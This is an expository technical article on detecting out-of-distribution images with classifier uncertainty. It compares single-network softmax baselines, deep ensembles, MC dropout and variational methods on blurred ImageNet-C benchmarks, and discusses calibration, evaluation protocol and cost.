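# Out-of-distribution detection for image classifiers: ensembles, MC dropout and variational methods on corrupted-image benchmarks

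## How a classifier's uncertainty can flag unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. It matters for image classifiers because they assign every image to one of a fixed list of classes, however little it resembles the training images. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017 and surveys many methods developed since. Some of these methods add a separate model of what normal images look like. Others use only the classifier's output and flag an image when the prediction is uncertain.

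Suppose a developer trains a classifier on sharp photographs, such as ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. A user then submits a photograph of a terrier so blurred that it shows little more than a brown patch on green. The system can label the picture anyway or flag it for a person to review. The blurred terrier is out-of-distribution for this classifier, while clean ImageNet test pictures are in-distribution.

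### From logits to a flag

The last layer of a classification network produces one real number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the K logits of an image into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the class probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. With logits of 2, 1.5 and 1, they are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Each list of probabilities is the predictive distribution for an image, and the label is the class with the highest probability. Both predictions give the same label, but the second is much less certain.

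A detector also needs a score u(x) that rises with the uncertainty of the prediction for image x, and a threshold t. It flags the image if u(x) > t. If the score is one minus the highest probability, the two predictions above score 0.06 and 0.49, and any threshold between those values flags only the second. A lower threshold catches more outliers but also rejects more clean images. The developer can choose a threshold without any outliers, for example by using the score that 5 percent of clean images exceed.

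This score, known as maximum softmax probability, is the standard single-network baseline. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and used photographs of scenes from another collection as outliers. In 95 percent of random pairs of one CIFAR-10 picture and one scene, the scene had the lower top probability (guessing would give 50 percent), but the average top probability on the scenes was still 72 percent. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the average top probability on pure random noise was 91 percent, yet the noise had the lower top probability in 90 percent of random pairs of one noise image and one digit.

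The top probability can therefore be a very poor measure of confidence and still rank images usefully. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the poor confidence estimates to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small changes in the logits into large changes in probability. For example, adding 1 to the top logit of the uncertain prediction above raises the top probability from 0.51 to 0.74.

### Confidence far from the training data

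A classifier can also be more confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common kind of network becomes arbitrarily confident on some inputs that look nothing like its training set. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs its input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, Vx + a. As an input x is multiplied by an ever larger factor α, αx eventually stays inside a single region, where the logits are αVx + a. The gaps between the logits then grow linearly with α, so the top softmax probability approaches 1. This holds for almost every x, provided no two rows of V are identical. Dividing all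 the logits by a constant does not help, since the gaps still grow without limit.

It is less clear how much this matters for blurred photographs. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues point out. Blurring keeps pixels in that range because it replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours. The theorem shows that the architecture does not guarantee low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but it does not predict high confidence on blurred images.

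There is even evidence that predictions can drift the other way, toward a constant, as inputs move further from the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, observed this tendency in a comparison across eight datasets, one of which used corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures as the shifted inputs. The constant was the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For an ordinary classifier, that guess is the frequency of each class in the training set, which is close to uniform when the classes are about equally common. Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers, where unfamiliar images produced internal features that overlapped less with the directions the weights respond to. The signal therefore shrank from layer to layer, and the output came to depend mainly on the network's fixed bias terms. They also found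 exceptions, including adversarial inputs (images altered on purpose to mislead a network), and they have no full account of when the drift occurs. Their results give a reason to expect even the one-network baseline to do fairly well on heavy blur, but don't guarantee it.

### Noisy data, uncertain models

The blurred terrier is hard to label for two reasons. The blur may have erased the details that separate a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier, in which case no classifier could tell them apart. Uncertainty from noise or ambiguity in the data is called aleatoric uncertainty. The network was also never trained on blurred pictures, and many networks that agree on sharp photographs might disagree about this one. Uncertainty about which model is right is called epistemic uncertainty.

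Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give the usual account that more data can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Whether more data helps, however, depends on where it comes from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, describes a world with two places, 0 and 1, and a hidden coin. Every training example comes from place 0, where the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to the hidden coin. At place 1, the label is the hidden coin's value. The uncertainty about that label is exactly one bit, and a billion more examples from place 0 would not reduce it, but one example from place 1 would eliminate it. By analogy, another million sharp photographs might do little to help a network classify blurred ones, while a modest number of blurred photographs might help a lot.

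The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is disputed. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that researchers use the two terms in incompatible ways and attributes this to the distinction being too simple for machine learning. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model. The distinction is still useful for explaining why one might want more than one network.

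The idea is to average the predictions of many networks that all fit the training data plausibly. With M networks whose weights are θ₁ to θ_M, the predictive distribution becomes

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m)$$

If two networks each give 0.95 to the same class, so does the average. If they give 0.95 to different classes, each of those classes ends up with about one half, and the disagreement shows as uncertainty. Three ways of getting the networks recur in the comparisons:

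- A deep ensemble consists of several networks that the developer trains separately from different random starts.
- Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) uses one network, and switches off a random part of it on each of many passes over the same image.
- Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a simple probability distribution over the weights, from which one can draw as many networks as needed.

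Some theory supports averaging predictions over a network's weights. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) studied two-class ReLU networks with a Gaussian distribution over the weights. Averaging approximately divides the logit by a factor that depends on how much the logit varies between draws of the weights. Far from the data, both the logit and this factor grow in proportion to distance, so the confidence levels off below 1. A distribution over only the last layer's weights is enough to produce this effect. In a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) note that these averaged networks can still be overconfident far from the data, and they add a component to correct this.

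The proof does not cover deep ensembles either. If every member is confident in the same wrong class, the average is as well. This is one of the main objections that Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) raise in *Position* to using predictive uncertainty for detection. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mix of CIFAR-10 pictures and photographs of house numbers. The house numbers tended to get the most uncertain predictions, but many ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures got similarly uncertain ones, so a threshold low enough to catch the house numbers would also reject many valid images. Aldomà and colleagues conclude that a system also needs to model how likely the image itself is, whatever its label.

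Young makes a different objection, that when each network fits a fixed training set exactly, the members' disagreement is only noise left over from their random starts, and a training setting determines its scale. This disagreement might still be higher for blurred images than for sharp ones, but it would be a poor measure of what the data leave uncertain.

### Calibration

Comparisons of these methods often report calibration alongside detection. A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured the shortfall by expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts n test predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting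 each bin B_m by its share of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

With 15 bins, a 152-layer network on ImageNet had an ECE of 5.48 percent. Guo and colleagues cut it to 1.86 percent by temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number T before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

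The developer picks the T that gives the true labels of a held-out set of images the highest likelihood. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities but keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear rescaling of the logits always preserves the predicted label. They also describe temperature scaling as still the most popular method for improving calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) applies it before comparing models, because differences in overall confidence can otherwise hide trends in calibration.

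Temperature scaling has a weakness in that the held-out images used to fit it are normally clean. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied it to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers and tested them on corrupted images. Calibration error was low for mild corruption and rose markedly as the corruption grew stronger.

A well-calibrated classifier can still be bad at detecting unfamiliar images. Ovadia and colleagues note that a classifier that ignored the image and always returned the class frequencies would be perfectly calibrated on clean data. But it would give every image the same score, so it could not detect anything. A poorly calibrated classifier can also be useful for detection, as with the digit network above, which was far too confident on noise but still ranked most of it correctly.

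### Whether a blurred picture should count as an outlier

Blurring a photo of a terrier is an example of covariate shift, which changes how images look but not their correct labels. A picture of something outside the classifier's 1,000 classes is an example of semantic shift, and any label the classifier gives it will be wrong. Yang and colleagues report that researchers mostly use covariate shift to test whether a classifier still works and semantic shift to test whether a detector works. *COOkeD* (2025) counts covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, on the grounds that the classifier should be able to label them, so by its definition a detector that flags blurred images is making a mistake.

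Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), writing mainly about medical images in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, disagree. A covariate shift can hide or destroy the features that a decision depends on. The classifier may then get the label right only by luck, so a correct label is not a reason to trust it. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes that may need separate detectors. A driving system should detect both unknown kinds of object and nightfall, because familiar objects are harder to recognise in the dark.

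Rejecting a heavily blurred image seems better than labelling it, since so much of the evidence for the label is gone. The case for rejecting a lightly blurred image is much weaker, because a classifier that labels it correctly has no obvious reason to reject it. Anthony and colleagues concede that covariate shifts range from harmless to ruinous and that there is no agreed cutoff. Ovadia and colleagues instead want uncertainty to rise gradually with the shift, provided that accuracy falls with it.

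A test on corrupted photographs therefore has to specify how strong the corruption is before its scores are very informative. It can then compare how well a single network, a deep ensemble, MC dropout and SVI separate clean images from corrupted ones. It is harder to determine what good separation shows about an estimator's uncertainty.

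## Building the set of blurred outliers

Most tests of this kind take their corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it from ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which researchers generally use as test images. They applied 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise.
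- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type has five severities, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation within a severity where they could. For example, each foggy picture has its own fog cloud. They saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files. They ask researchers not to train on the corruptions, since a network fitted to them would look more robust than it is.

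Hendrycks and Dietterich supply Gaussian blur, speckle noise, spatter and colour saturation as four extra corruptions, separate from the 15 types, for checking and tuning a model during development. A developer who followed their advice may therefore have already tuned on Gaussian blur before testing detection on it.

To compare networks, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates E over the five severities s of a corruption c, and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older and weaker network:

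$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Multiplying this ratio by AlexNet's average error on the same corruption gives an ordinary error rate. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network common in ImageNet comparisons, mislabels 23.9 percent of clean pictures. Its ratio for brightness is 57 percent, and AlexNet's average error on brightened pictures is 56.5 percent, so ResNet-50 mislabels about 32 percent of them. The same calculation gives about 62 percent for defocus blur and 74 percent for frosted glass.

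### What Gaussian blur does to a picture

Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours and gives the nearer ones more weight. The operation is a convolution: one slides a grid of weights, called the kernel, over the picture and takes the weighted sum at every position. If I(x, y) is the value of one colour channel at a pixel, the blurred value is

$$B(x,y) = \sum_{i,j} G_\sigma(i,j)\, I(x-i,\,y-j), \qquad G_\sigma(i,j) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\, e^{-(i^2+j^2)/(2\sigma^2)}$$

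The software rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The width σ, measured in pixels, sets the strength of the blur. The machine-learning library YAMLE, whose corruption code is adapted from the original ImageNet-C code, uses widths from 1 to 6 pixels for ImageNet images and much smaller widths for 32×32-pixel images such as those in CIFAR-10.

Blur hurts fine detail most. It multiplies the contrast of smooth light and dark stripes that repeat every P pixels by exp(−2π²σ²/P²), which gives the middle columns of this table:

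| Severity | σ for ImageNet | Contrast left, stripes every 10 pixels | Contrast left, stripes every 20 pixels | σ for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 82% | 95% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 45% | 82% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 17% | 64% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4% | 45% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.08% | 17% | 1.0 |

At severity 5, the 10-pixel stripes are so faint that rounding to whole brightness levels erases them. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a terrier would lose the texture of its coat and probably its eyes, but the outline of its body would remain visible. The kernel at this severity is about 3 percent as wide as the picture on both datasets. At severity 1, it is almost three times as wide relative to the picture on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, so the same severity number can represent different amounts of blur relative to picture size.

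Hendrycks and Dietterich do not list ResNet-50's error on Gaussian blur, but defocus blur is a close substitute. It averages pixels over a disc, whose radius in YAMLE grows from 3 to 10 pixels. This spreads each pixel about as far as a Gaussian kernel with σ between 1.5 and 5. AlexNet's average errors on the two blurs are also similar, at 82.0 percent for defocus and 78.7 percent for Gaussian. ResNet-50's accuracy on Gaussian blur is therefore probably around 40 percent averaged over the five severities, down from 76 percent on clean pictures, and well below 40 percent at severity 5.

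### Clean pictures against the same pictures blurred

*Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* (Krishnan and Tickoo, 2020) uses what is now the usual protocol. The networks train only on clean ImageNet images. Each method then gives an uncertainty score to each of the 50,000 clean test images and its corrupted copy, and the metrics measure how well the scores separate clean images from corrupted ones. The paper's main ImageNet test uses Gaussian blur at severity 5.

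Using the same photographs for the clean and blurred groups gives both the same dogs, boats and teapots in the same proportions, so a difference in scores must come from the blurring or from how the files were processed. With separate photographs, one group might contain harder classes.

The pairing can also be misleading, because a deployed system never receives the sharp version of a blurred picture. Suppose blur raises an easy photograph's score from 0.2 to 0.3 and a hard one's from 0.5 to 0.6. Comparing each picture with its own blurred version would identify the blurred one every time. But no threshold separates the clean pictures from the blurred ones, since the blurred easy picture scores lower than the clean hard one. Of the four ways to match a clean picture with a blurred one, the blurred picture scores higher in only three. The metrics should therefore compare scores across photographs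 and ignore the pairing.

Treating the 100,000 files as independent also gives the wrong margin of error. Blurring a random half of the photographs and leaving the other half clean would avoid the overlap but halve the data.

### Choosing the corruption and its strength

Detection results depend heavily on the type of corruption. When Krishnan and Tickoo tested an ordinary single network at severity 5, the corrupted picture had the more uncertain prediction in 93 percent of random pairs for Gaussian blur but only 71 percent for brightness. This is unsurprising, because brightening a photograph leaves most of the evidence for its label intact. Reporting only one corruption can therefore make detection look nearly solved or quite poor.

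A mixture of corruptions is closer to practice, where a developer rarely knows what will go wrong with the camera, but the corruptions are difficult to weight. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs. Real frequencies are hard to find, however, and their summary score weights all 15 types equally. Results can also depend on whether the corrupted images are pooled or the results for each type are averaged. If the groups are equally large, both methods give the same share of correctly ranked random pairs, but they give different values for the best accuracy at a threshold. Averaging lets each corruption have its own threshold, while a deployed detector has to use one threshold for all of them.

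Severity is harder to choose. Mild corruption leaves little for a detector to pick up, while strong corruption is so easy to detect that nearly every method works. On one of the 16 corruptions that Krishnan and Tickoo tested at severity 5, all nine methods ranked between 98.7 and 99.5 percent of random pairs correctly, a range too narrow to show much about which method is best. Gaussian blur leaves more room for improvement, but the single network already ranks 93 percent of pairs correctly, so no method can improve on it by more than seven points.

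*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a vision model's internal representations, leaves out severity 5 for a different reason: it alters the pictures too drastically. That seems sensible when testing whether a model can still recognise things. A detection test has more reason to include severity 5, but results at all five severities would be more informative, since they also show whether the score rises as accuracy falls.

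### Differences between the files

A detector can respond to how the test files were made as well as to the blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that images with Gaussian noise also have slight JPEG artifacts because of the file format. Blurred images have them too. The clean ImageNet photographs are also JPEG files, but they have not had the extra resizing and compression.

Resizing could have a larger effect. TensorFlow's version of ImageNet-C stores images at 224 by 224 pixels, while the original ImageNet images are usually larger. The networks in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) mostly take 384 by 384 pixel inputs. A developer who uses both datasets with such a network has to enlarge the corrupted images and shrink most of the clean ones, which would make the clean images sharper even if the others had not been deliberately blurred.

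These details also vary between versions of the benchmark. According to the release notes for TensorFlow's dataset, one update fixed the order of cropping and resizing and the file encoding. Google's benchmark code (GitVerse hosts a copy) has a setting for using either the published corrupted images or standard images that the program corrupts itself. Results labelled "Gaussian blur, severity 5" in two papers may therefore come from slightly different images.

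Image preparation can differ even within one comparison. Krishnan and Tickoo used predictions from the earlier benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues to compute results for the single network, the ensemble and MC dropout, but they trained and ran their variational networks themselves. Reusing predictions saves a lot of computing and provides baselines that others had tuned. However, a small difference in image preparation could help or hurt one set of methods.

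Light JPEG compression probably affects the uncertainty score of a network trained only on clean pictures much less than a 6-pixel blur does. Compression could matter much more at severity 1, or for a detector trained on corrupted files. One way to check is to pass the clean photographs through the same cropping, resizing and saving steps without blurring them. If a detector can tell these pictures from the clean test pictures, part of its score on the blurred pictures comes from the processing.

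### Tuning on one kind of outlier and testing on another

A developer who knows that the test will use Gaussian blur could train a second network to tell sharp pictures from blurred ones. That network would score almost perfectly on the test but might be useless for detecting pictures corrupted with snow. Choosing a temperature, a dropout rate or an outlier score by its result on blurred pictures is a milder form of the same mistake, because it also fits the detector to the corruption used in the test.

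Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, proposed a guard against this, called OD-test. It uses three datasets: a source of normal images, a validation set of outliers, and a target set of different outliers. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the classifier, or whatever else the detector needs, on the source's training images.
2. Use held-out source images and the validation outliers to set the detector's free parameters. For a detector based on the top softmax probability, the only one is the threshold.
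3. Measure accuracy on the source's test images and the target outliers, with equal numbers of each.
4. Repeat with other combinations of validation and target sets, and average the results.

Shafaei and colleagues showed why the third dataset matters by training an ordinary classifier to separate source images from validation outliers. The classifier was nearly perfect on new images from the same two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68 percent on a third dataset, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

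Shafaei and colleagues ran 308 such experiments for each method, using other image collections and random noise as outliers. On average, MC dropout was more accurate than a deep ensemble of five networks, but a simpler detector that learned a boundary from one network's logits was more accurate than both. They suggest that training on adversarial examples, a step that many later ensembles omit, may have hurt the ensemble. None of their outliers were corrupted photographs, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods would rank on blurred images.

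The procedure is easy to adapt to blurred outliers. A developer could set the threshold on clean and noisy images, then test on clean and blurred ones. Shafaei and colleagues warn that a detector can do well by overfitting when the validation and target outliers are too similar, so defocus blur would be a poor validation set for a test on Gaussian blur. A detector with nothing to tune can skip the validation step.

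Most tests on blurred pictures fall short of this standard in one respect, because detection accuracy, one of the usual metrics, uses the threshold that works best on the test outliers themselves. Fitting a single threshold to 100,000 pictures leaves little room for overfitting, but the result is still better than a developer could expect without knowing what the outliers would look like. For example, a threshold that suits severity 5 blur would probably miss many pictures at severity 2.

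### The dispute over blurred dogs

All of this assumes that a detector should flag a blurred dog. The reason to flag it is that low error on one distribution does not by itself imply anything about error on another, as Shafaei and colleagues point out. They therefore count any image that is unlikely to come from the training distribution as an outlier, even a familiar object from an unfamiliar angle. The concern about error is justified for heavy blur, where ResNet-50 gets most of the labels wrong.

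*COOkeD* takes the opposing view that "dog" is still the right label for a blurred dog and the classifier should still get it right. Yang and colleagues developed this view in 2022 under the name full-spectrum detection, and the benchmark OpenOOD v1.5 includes such a test. Clean and corrupted pictures of known classes form the in-distribution group, and pictures of unknown classes are the outliers. A detector that flags 90 percent of heavily blurred dogs does very well on the blur test, but those flags count as false alarms under full-spectrum rules.

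Classifiers have become more robust to corruption, which supports the full-spectrum view. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet's standard training images fell from 76.8 percent accuracy on clean images to 46.1 percent on average over 19 corruptions and all severities. A large transformer pretrained on 300 million images fell only from 88.3 to 78.7 percent. If accuracy no longer collapses on corrupted images, the main reason for rejecting them is much weaker.

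It may also be possible to repair a network's response to a corrupted picture. Fuchs, Knoll and Pernkopf (2021), in *Distribution Mismatch Correction for Improved Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, record the typical spread of values inside each layer on training images. At test time they sort the values a new picture produces and shift them towards that spread, while a second term limits how far they move. They report better classification under intense corruption without retraining. A system that uses such a correction would detect blur in order to fix its effects rather than to reject the picture.

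I think the disagreement is largely about costs, which differ between applications.

Suppose a wrong label is c times as bad as having a person review a rejected picture. If a system has to treat all pictures of one kind alike, rejecting them is better whenever c times the error rate exceeds one. With ResNet-50's average error rates, it is better to reject defocused pictures when c is above about 1.6, and brightened pictures when c is above about 3.1. A hospital's system might therefore reject both kinds, while a photo album's might reject neither.

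Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What classifiers know what they don’t?*, object to blur tests on other grounds, arguing that handcrafted changes such as blur and noise make for "simplistic benchmarking" and teach little about real-world uncertainty. Their benchmark, UIMNET, uses pictures of classes that the classifier was not trained on as outliers. To make these hard to detect, they averaged a network's internal features for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and grouped similar classes into a tree. They took 266 classes from one side of the tree as in-distribution and 266 from the other side as outliers. Both groups come from the same collection, so differences in sharpness, compression or camera give a detector little help.

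The objection has some force for Gaussian blur. Fog varies from picture to picture, but blur at a given severity applies the same filter to all 50,000 outliers. Shafaei and colleagues likewise found low-level image statistics much easier to separate than high-level concepts. But real cameras do produce blurred pictures, and there is some evidence that results on synthetic blur carry over to naturally blurred photographs. UIMNET also can't replace a blur test, because its outliers have no correct label among the classifier's classes. Blurred pictures keep their original labels, so one can check whether the predictions a detector flags are the ones the classifier gets wrong.

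## Training deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Deep ensembles average the predictions of separately trained networks, while MC dropout averages predictions from random parts of a single network. This difference affects how much computation each method needs and how much its predictions can differ on a blurred image.

### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the method as a simpler alternative to Bayesian networks. For an image classifier it works as follows:

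1. Choose an architecture and a loss that is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, qualifies.
2. Draw M sets of starting weights at random. The recommended default is M = 5.
3. Train each network on the whole training set, shuffled differently for each network.
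4. Run each test image through all M networks and average the probabilities to get the predictive distribution.

The softmax is applied to each network's logits before averaging. Suppose two networks classify a picture as a terrier or a spaniel. The first network's terrier logit is 5 above its spaniel logit, and the second's is 1 below. Their terrier probabilities are 0.99 and 0.27, which average to 0.63. Averaging the logits first would give a gap of 2 and a probability of 0.88, which hides most of the disagreement.

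The original deep ensemble recipe has an optional adversarial training step, which adds a copy of each training image with every pixel shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss. This helped at every ensemble size on images of handwritten digits, but on images of house numbers the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

Older ensemble methods often train each member on a random resample of the data, a technique called bagging. A sample of N pictures drawn with replacement from a set of N contains only about 63 percent of the distinct pictures. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse. Neural networks generally do better with more data, and random starting weights already make the members differ.

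Random starts have this effect because the training loss, a function of millions of weights, has many separate low regions. Gradient descent moves downhill from its starting point, so two random starts usually end in different ones. Gillis and Trappenberg describe high-loss barriers between these regions.

Networks with different weights can still make the same predictions. For example, reordering the units in a hidden layer along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared the predictions directly. They found that ensemble members tend to represent different functions, while popular variational methods tend to stay near a single solution. They offer this as an explanation for why ensembles do better on shifted data. Training fits all the members to the same sharp photographs, but does not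 make them agree on blurred ones.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Developers originally used dropout to reduce overfitting. It sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. They normally switch it off at test time. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on:

1. Add dropout to some or all layers, and choose the dropout rate r, the probability of setting a unit to zero.
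2. Train the network with dropout on.
3. Run each test image through the network T times with dropout still on, drawing a new random set of units to drop each time.
4. Average the T sets of probabilities.

If M_i is the trained weight matrix of layer i, pass t uses a thinned version of it:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, \hat{W}^{(t)}), \qquad \hat{W}_i^{(t)} = M_i \, \mathrm{diag}(z_i^{(t)})$$

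Each entry of z is 0 with probability r and 1 otherwise, so a zero removes one input to the layer. The thinned networks share all their remaining weights, whereas the members of a deep ensemble share none.

Gal and Ghahramani argue that this averaging approximates Bayesian inference. A Bayesian would average predictions over the posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the training data, but it is far too complicated to compute for a large network. Variational inference instead picks a simpler family of distributions q and finds the member closest to the posterior. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions are equal. Finding the closest q amounts to minimising

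$$-\sum_{n} \int q(\omega) \log p(y_n \mid x_n, \omega) \, d\omega + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega) \,\|\, p(\omega)\big)$$

where ω stands for all the weights and p(ω) is the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data.

In this argument, q is the distribution that dropout produces, and the matrices M_i are its adjustable parameters. Sampling one random set of dropped units per image gives an unbiased estimate of the first term, and this estimate is the usual loss with dropout on. The KL term is approximately a penalty on squared weights, known as weight decay, which most developers already use. Ordinary dropout training therefore already minimises the variational objective, and only the test procedure has to change. The distribution q approximates the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a layered probability model over functions.

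### Whether dropout is really Bayesian

The main objection to interpreting MC dropout as approximate Bayesian inference is that the spread of its predictions depends on a dropout rate the developer chose, while a posterior has to depend on the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore find it more plausible to interpret MC dropout as an ensemble with shared weights when the rate has not been tuned on the data.

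A model with one weight shows the problem. Suppose noisy measurements follow y = wx, and a developer fits w with a dropout rate of 0.1. With plenty of data, the fitted weight is w. At test time, dropout keeps this weight in 90 percent of forward passes and sets it to zero in the other 10 percent, so its standard deviation is 0.3w. More data would shrink the true posterior toward a point but would not reduce this spread.

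One response is to learn the dropout rate. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical safety methods, describes learning a separate rate for each layer by gradient descent, using a smooth approximation of dropout's on-off choice. In the one-weight model, the learned rate would fall towards zero as the data accumulated. Gal and Ghahramani also report that networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 ended training with almost the same uncertainty on a small regression problem, which suggests that the weights of a larger network can partly compensate for the rate.

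Learning the dropout rate does not answer the deeper criticism in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) that dropout changes the Bayesian model instead of approximating the posterior of the original one. On test problems with a known exact answer, dropout's predictive distribution gave zero probability to the true model. Gal and Ghahramani expected that distribution to have many separate peaks, but the paper attributes the peaks to the design of dropout, because the true distribution does not have them. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) compares MC dropout with Gaussian processes and Bayesian networks, and cites earlier criticism that it is highly sensitive to the dropout settings.

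Given these objections, the Bayesian derivation seems to offer little reason to trust the size of dropout's uncertainty estimates. Dropout may still work as a detector, because a detector only needs to score outliers higher than in-distribution images.

### Choosing the dropout rate and layers

At a dropout rate of zero, every forward pass is identical and MC dropout reduces to a single network. A very high rate removes so much of the network that accuracy falls. Published rates vary widely. Gal and Ghahramani used 0.005 and 0.05 for small regression networks and 0.5 for a digit classifier. On handwritten digits, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that 0.1 worked better than 0.5 when they applied dropout after every hidden layer.

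It seems best to choose the dropout rate by the likelihood of the true labels on held-out clean photographs rather than by the detection score on blurred ones. The developer has to train a new network for each candidate rate, so trying five rates takes as much training as a five-member ensemble.

In theory, Monte Carlo dropout requires dropout before every weight layer, as Gal and Ghahramani specify in their appendix. In their digit classifier, however, they applied it only before the last layer, a placement they describe as usual for image networks. Residual networks such as ResNet-50 often have no dropout, so a developer has to add it and retrain the network.

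Ovadia and colleagues tested, as a separate method, a weaker variant that applies dropout only before the last layer. The rest of the network computes the same features h on every pass, and only the final linear step varies. If the earlier layers give an image of a blurred terrier the features of a sharp spaniel, the last layer receives those misleading features on every pass. Full dropout also varies the earlier layers, so both the features and the predicted class can differ between passes.

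The final step may also vary less on unfamiliar pictures. If the software divides the surviving features by 1 − r to keep their average unchanged, as is usual, the variance of the logit for class k is

$$\mathrm{Var}(z_k) = \frac{r}{1-r} \sum_j W_{kj}^2 h_j^2$$

With last-layer dropout, halving every feature halves the standard deviation of the logits across dropout samples. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs can produce smaller features in the later layers. If blurring has this effect, the logits could vary less for blurred images than for sharp ones. The averaged prediction could still become more uncertain, because smaller features also bring the logits closer together.

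Last-layer dropout does detect some shifts. Gal and Ghahramani gradually rotated an image of the digit 1 and ran 100 passes at each angle. The predicted digit changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7, and at the intermediate angles the outputs varied widely between passes. Last-layer dropout also takes very little extra computation, because the earlier layers need to run only once per image.

### What the methods cost

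The table gives costs for ResNet-50, which has about 25.6 million weights. It leaves out any training spent on choosing settings.

| Method | Training runs | Stored weights | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 26 million | 1 |
| Deep ensemble, 5 members | 5 | 128 million | 5 |
| Deep ensemble, 10 members | 10 | 256 million | 10 |
| MC dropout, 30 passes | 1 | 26 million | 30 |
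| MC dropout, 128 passes | 1 | 26 million | 128 |
| Last-layer dropout, 128 passes | 1 | 26 million | 1, plus 128 of the last layer |

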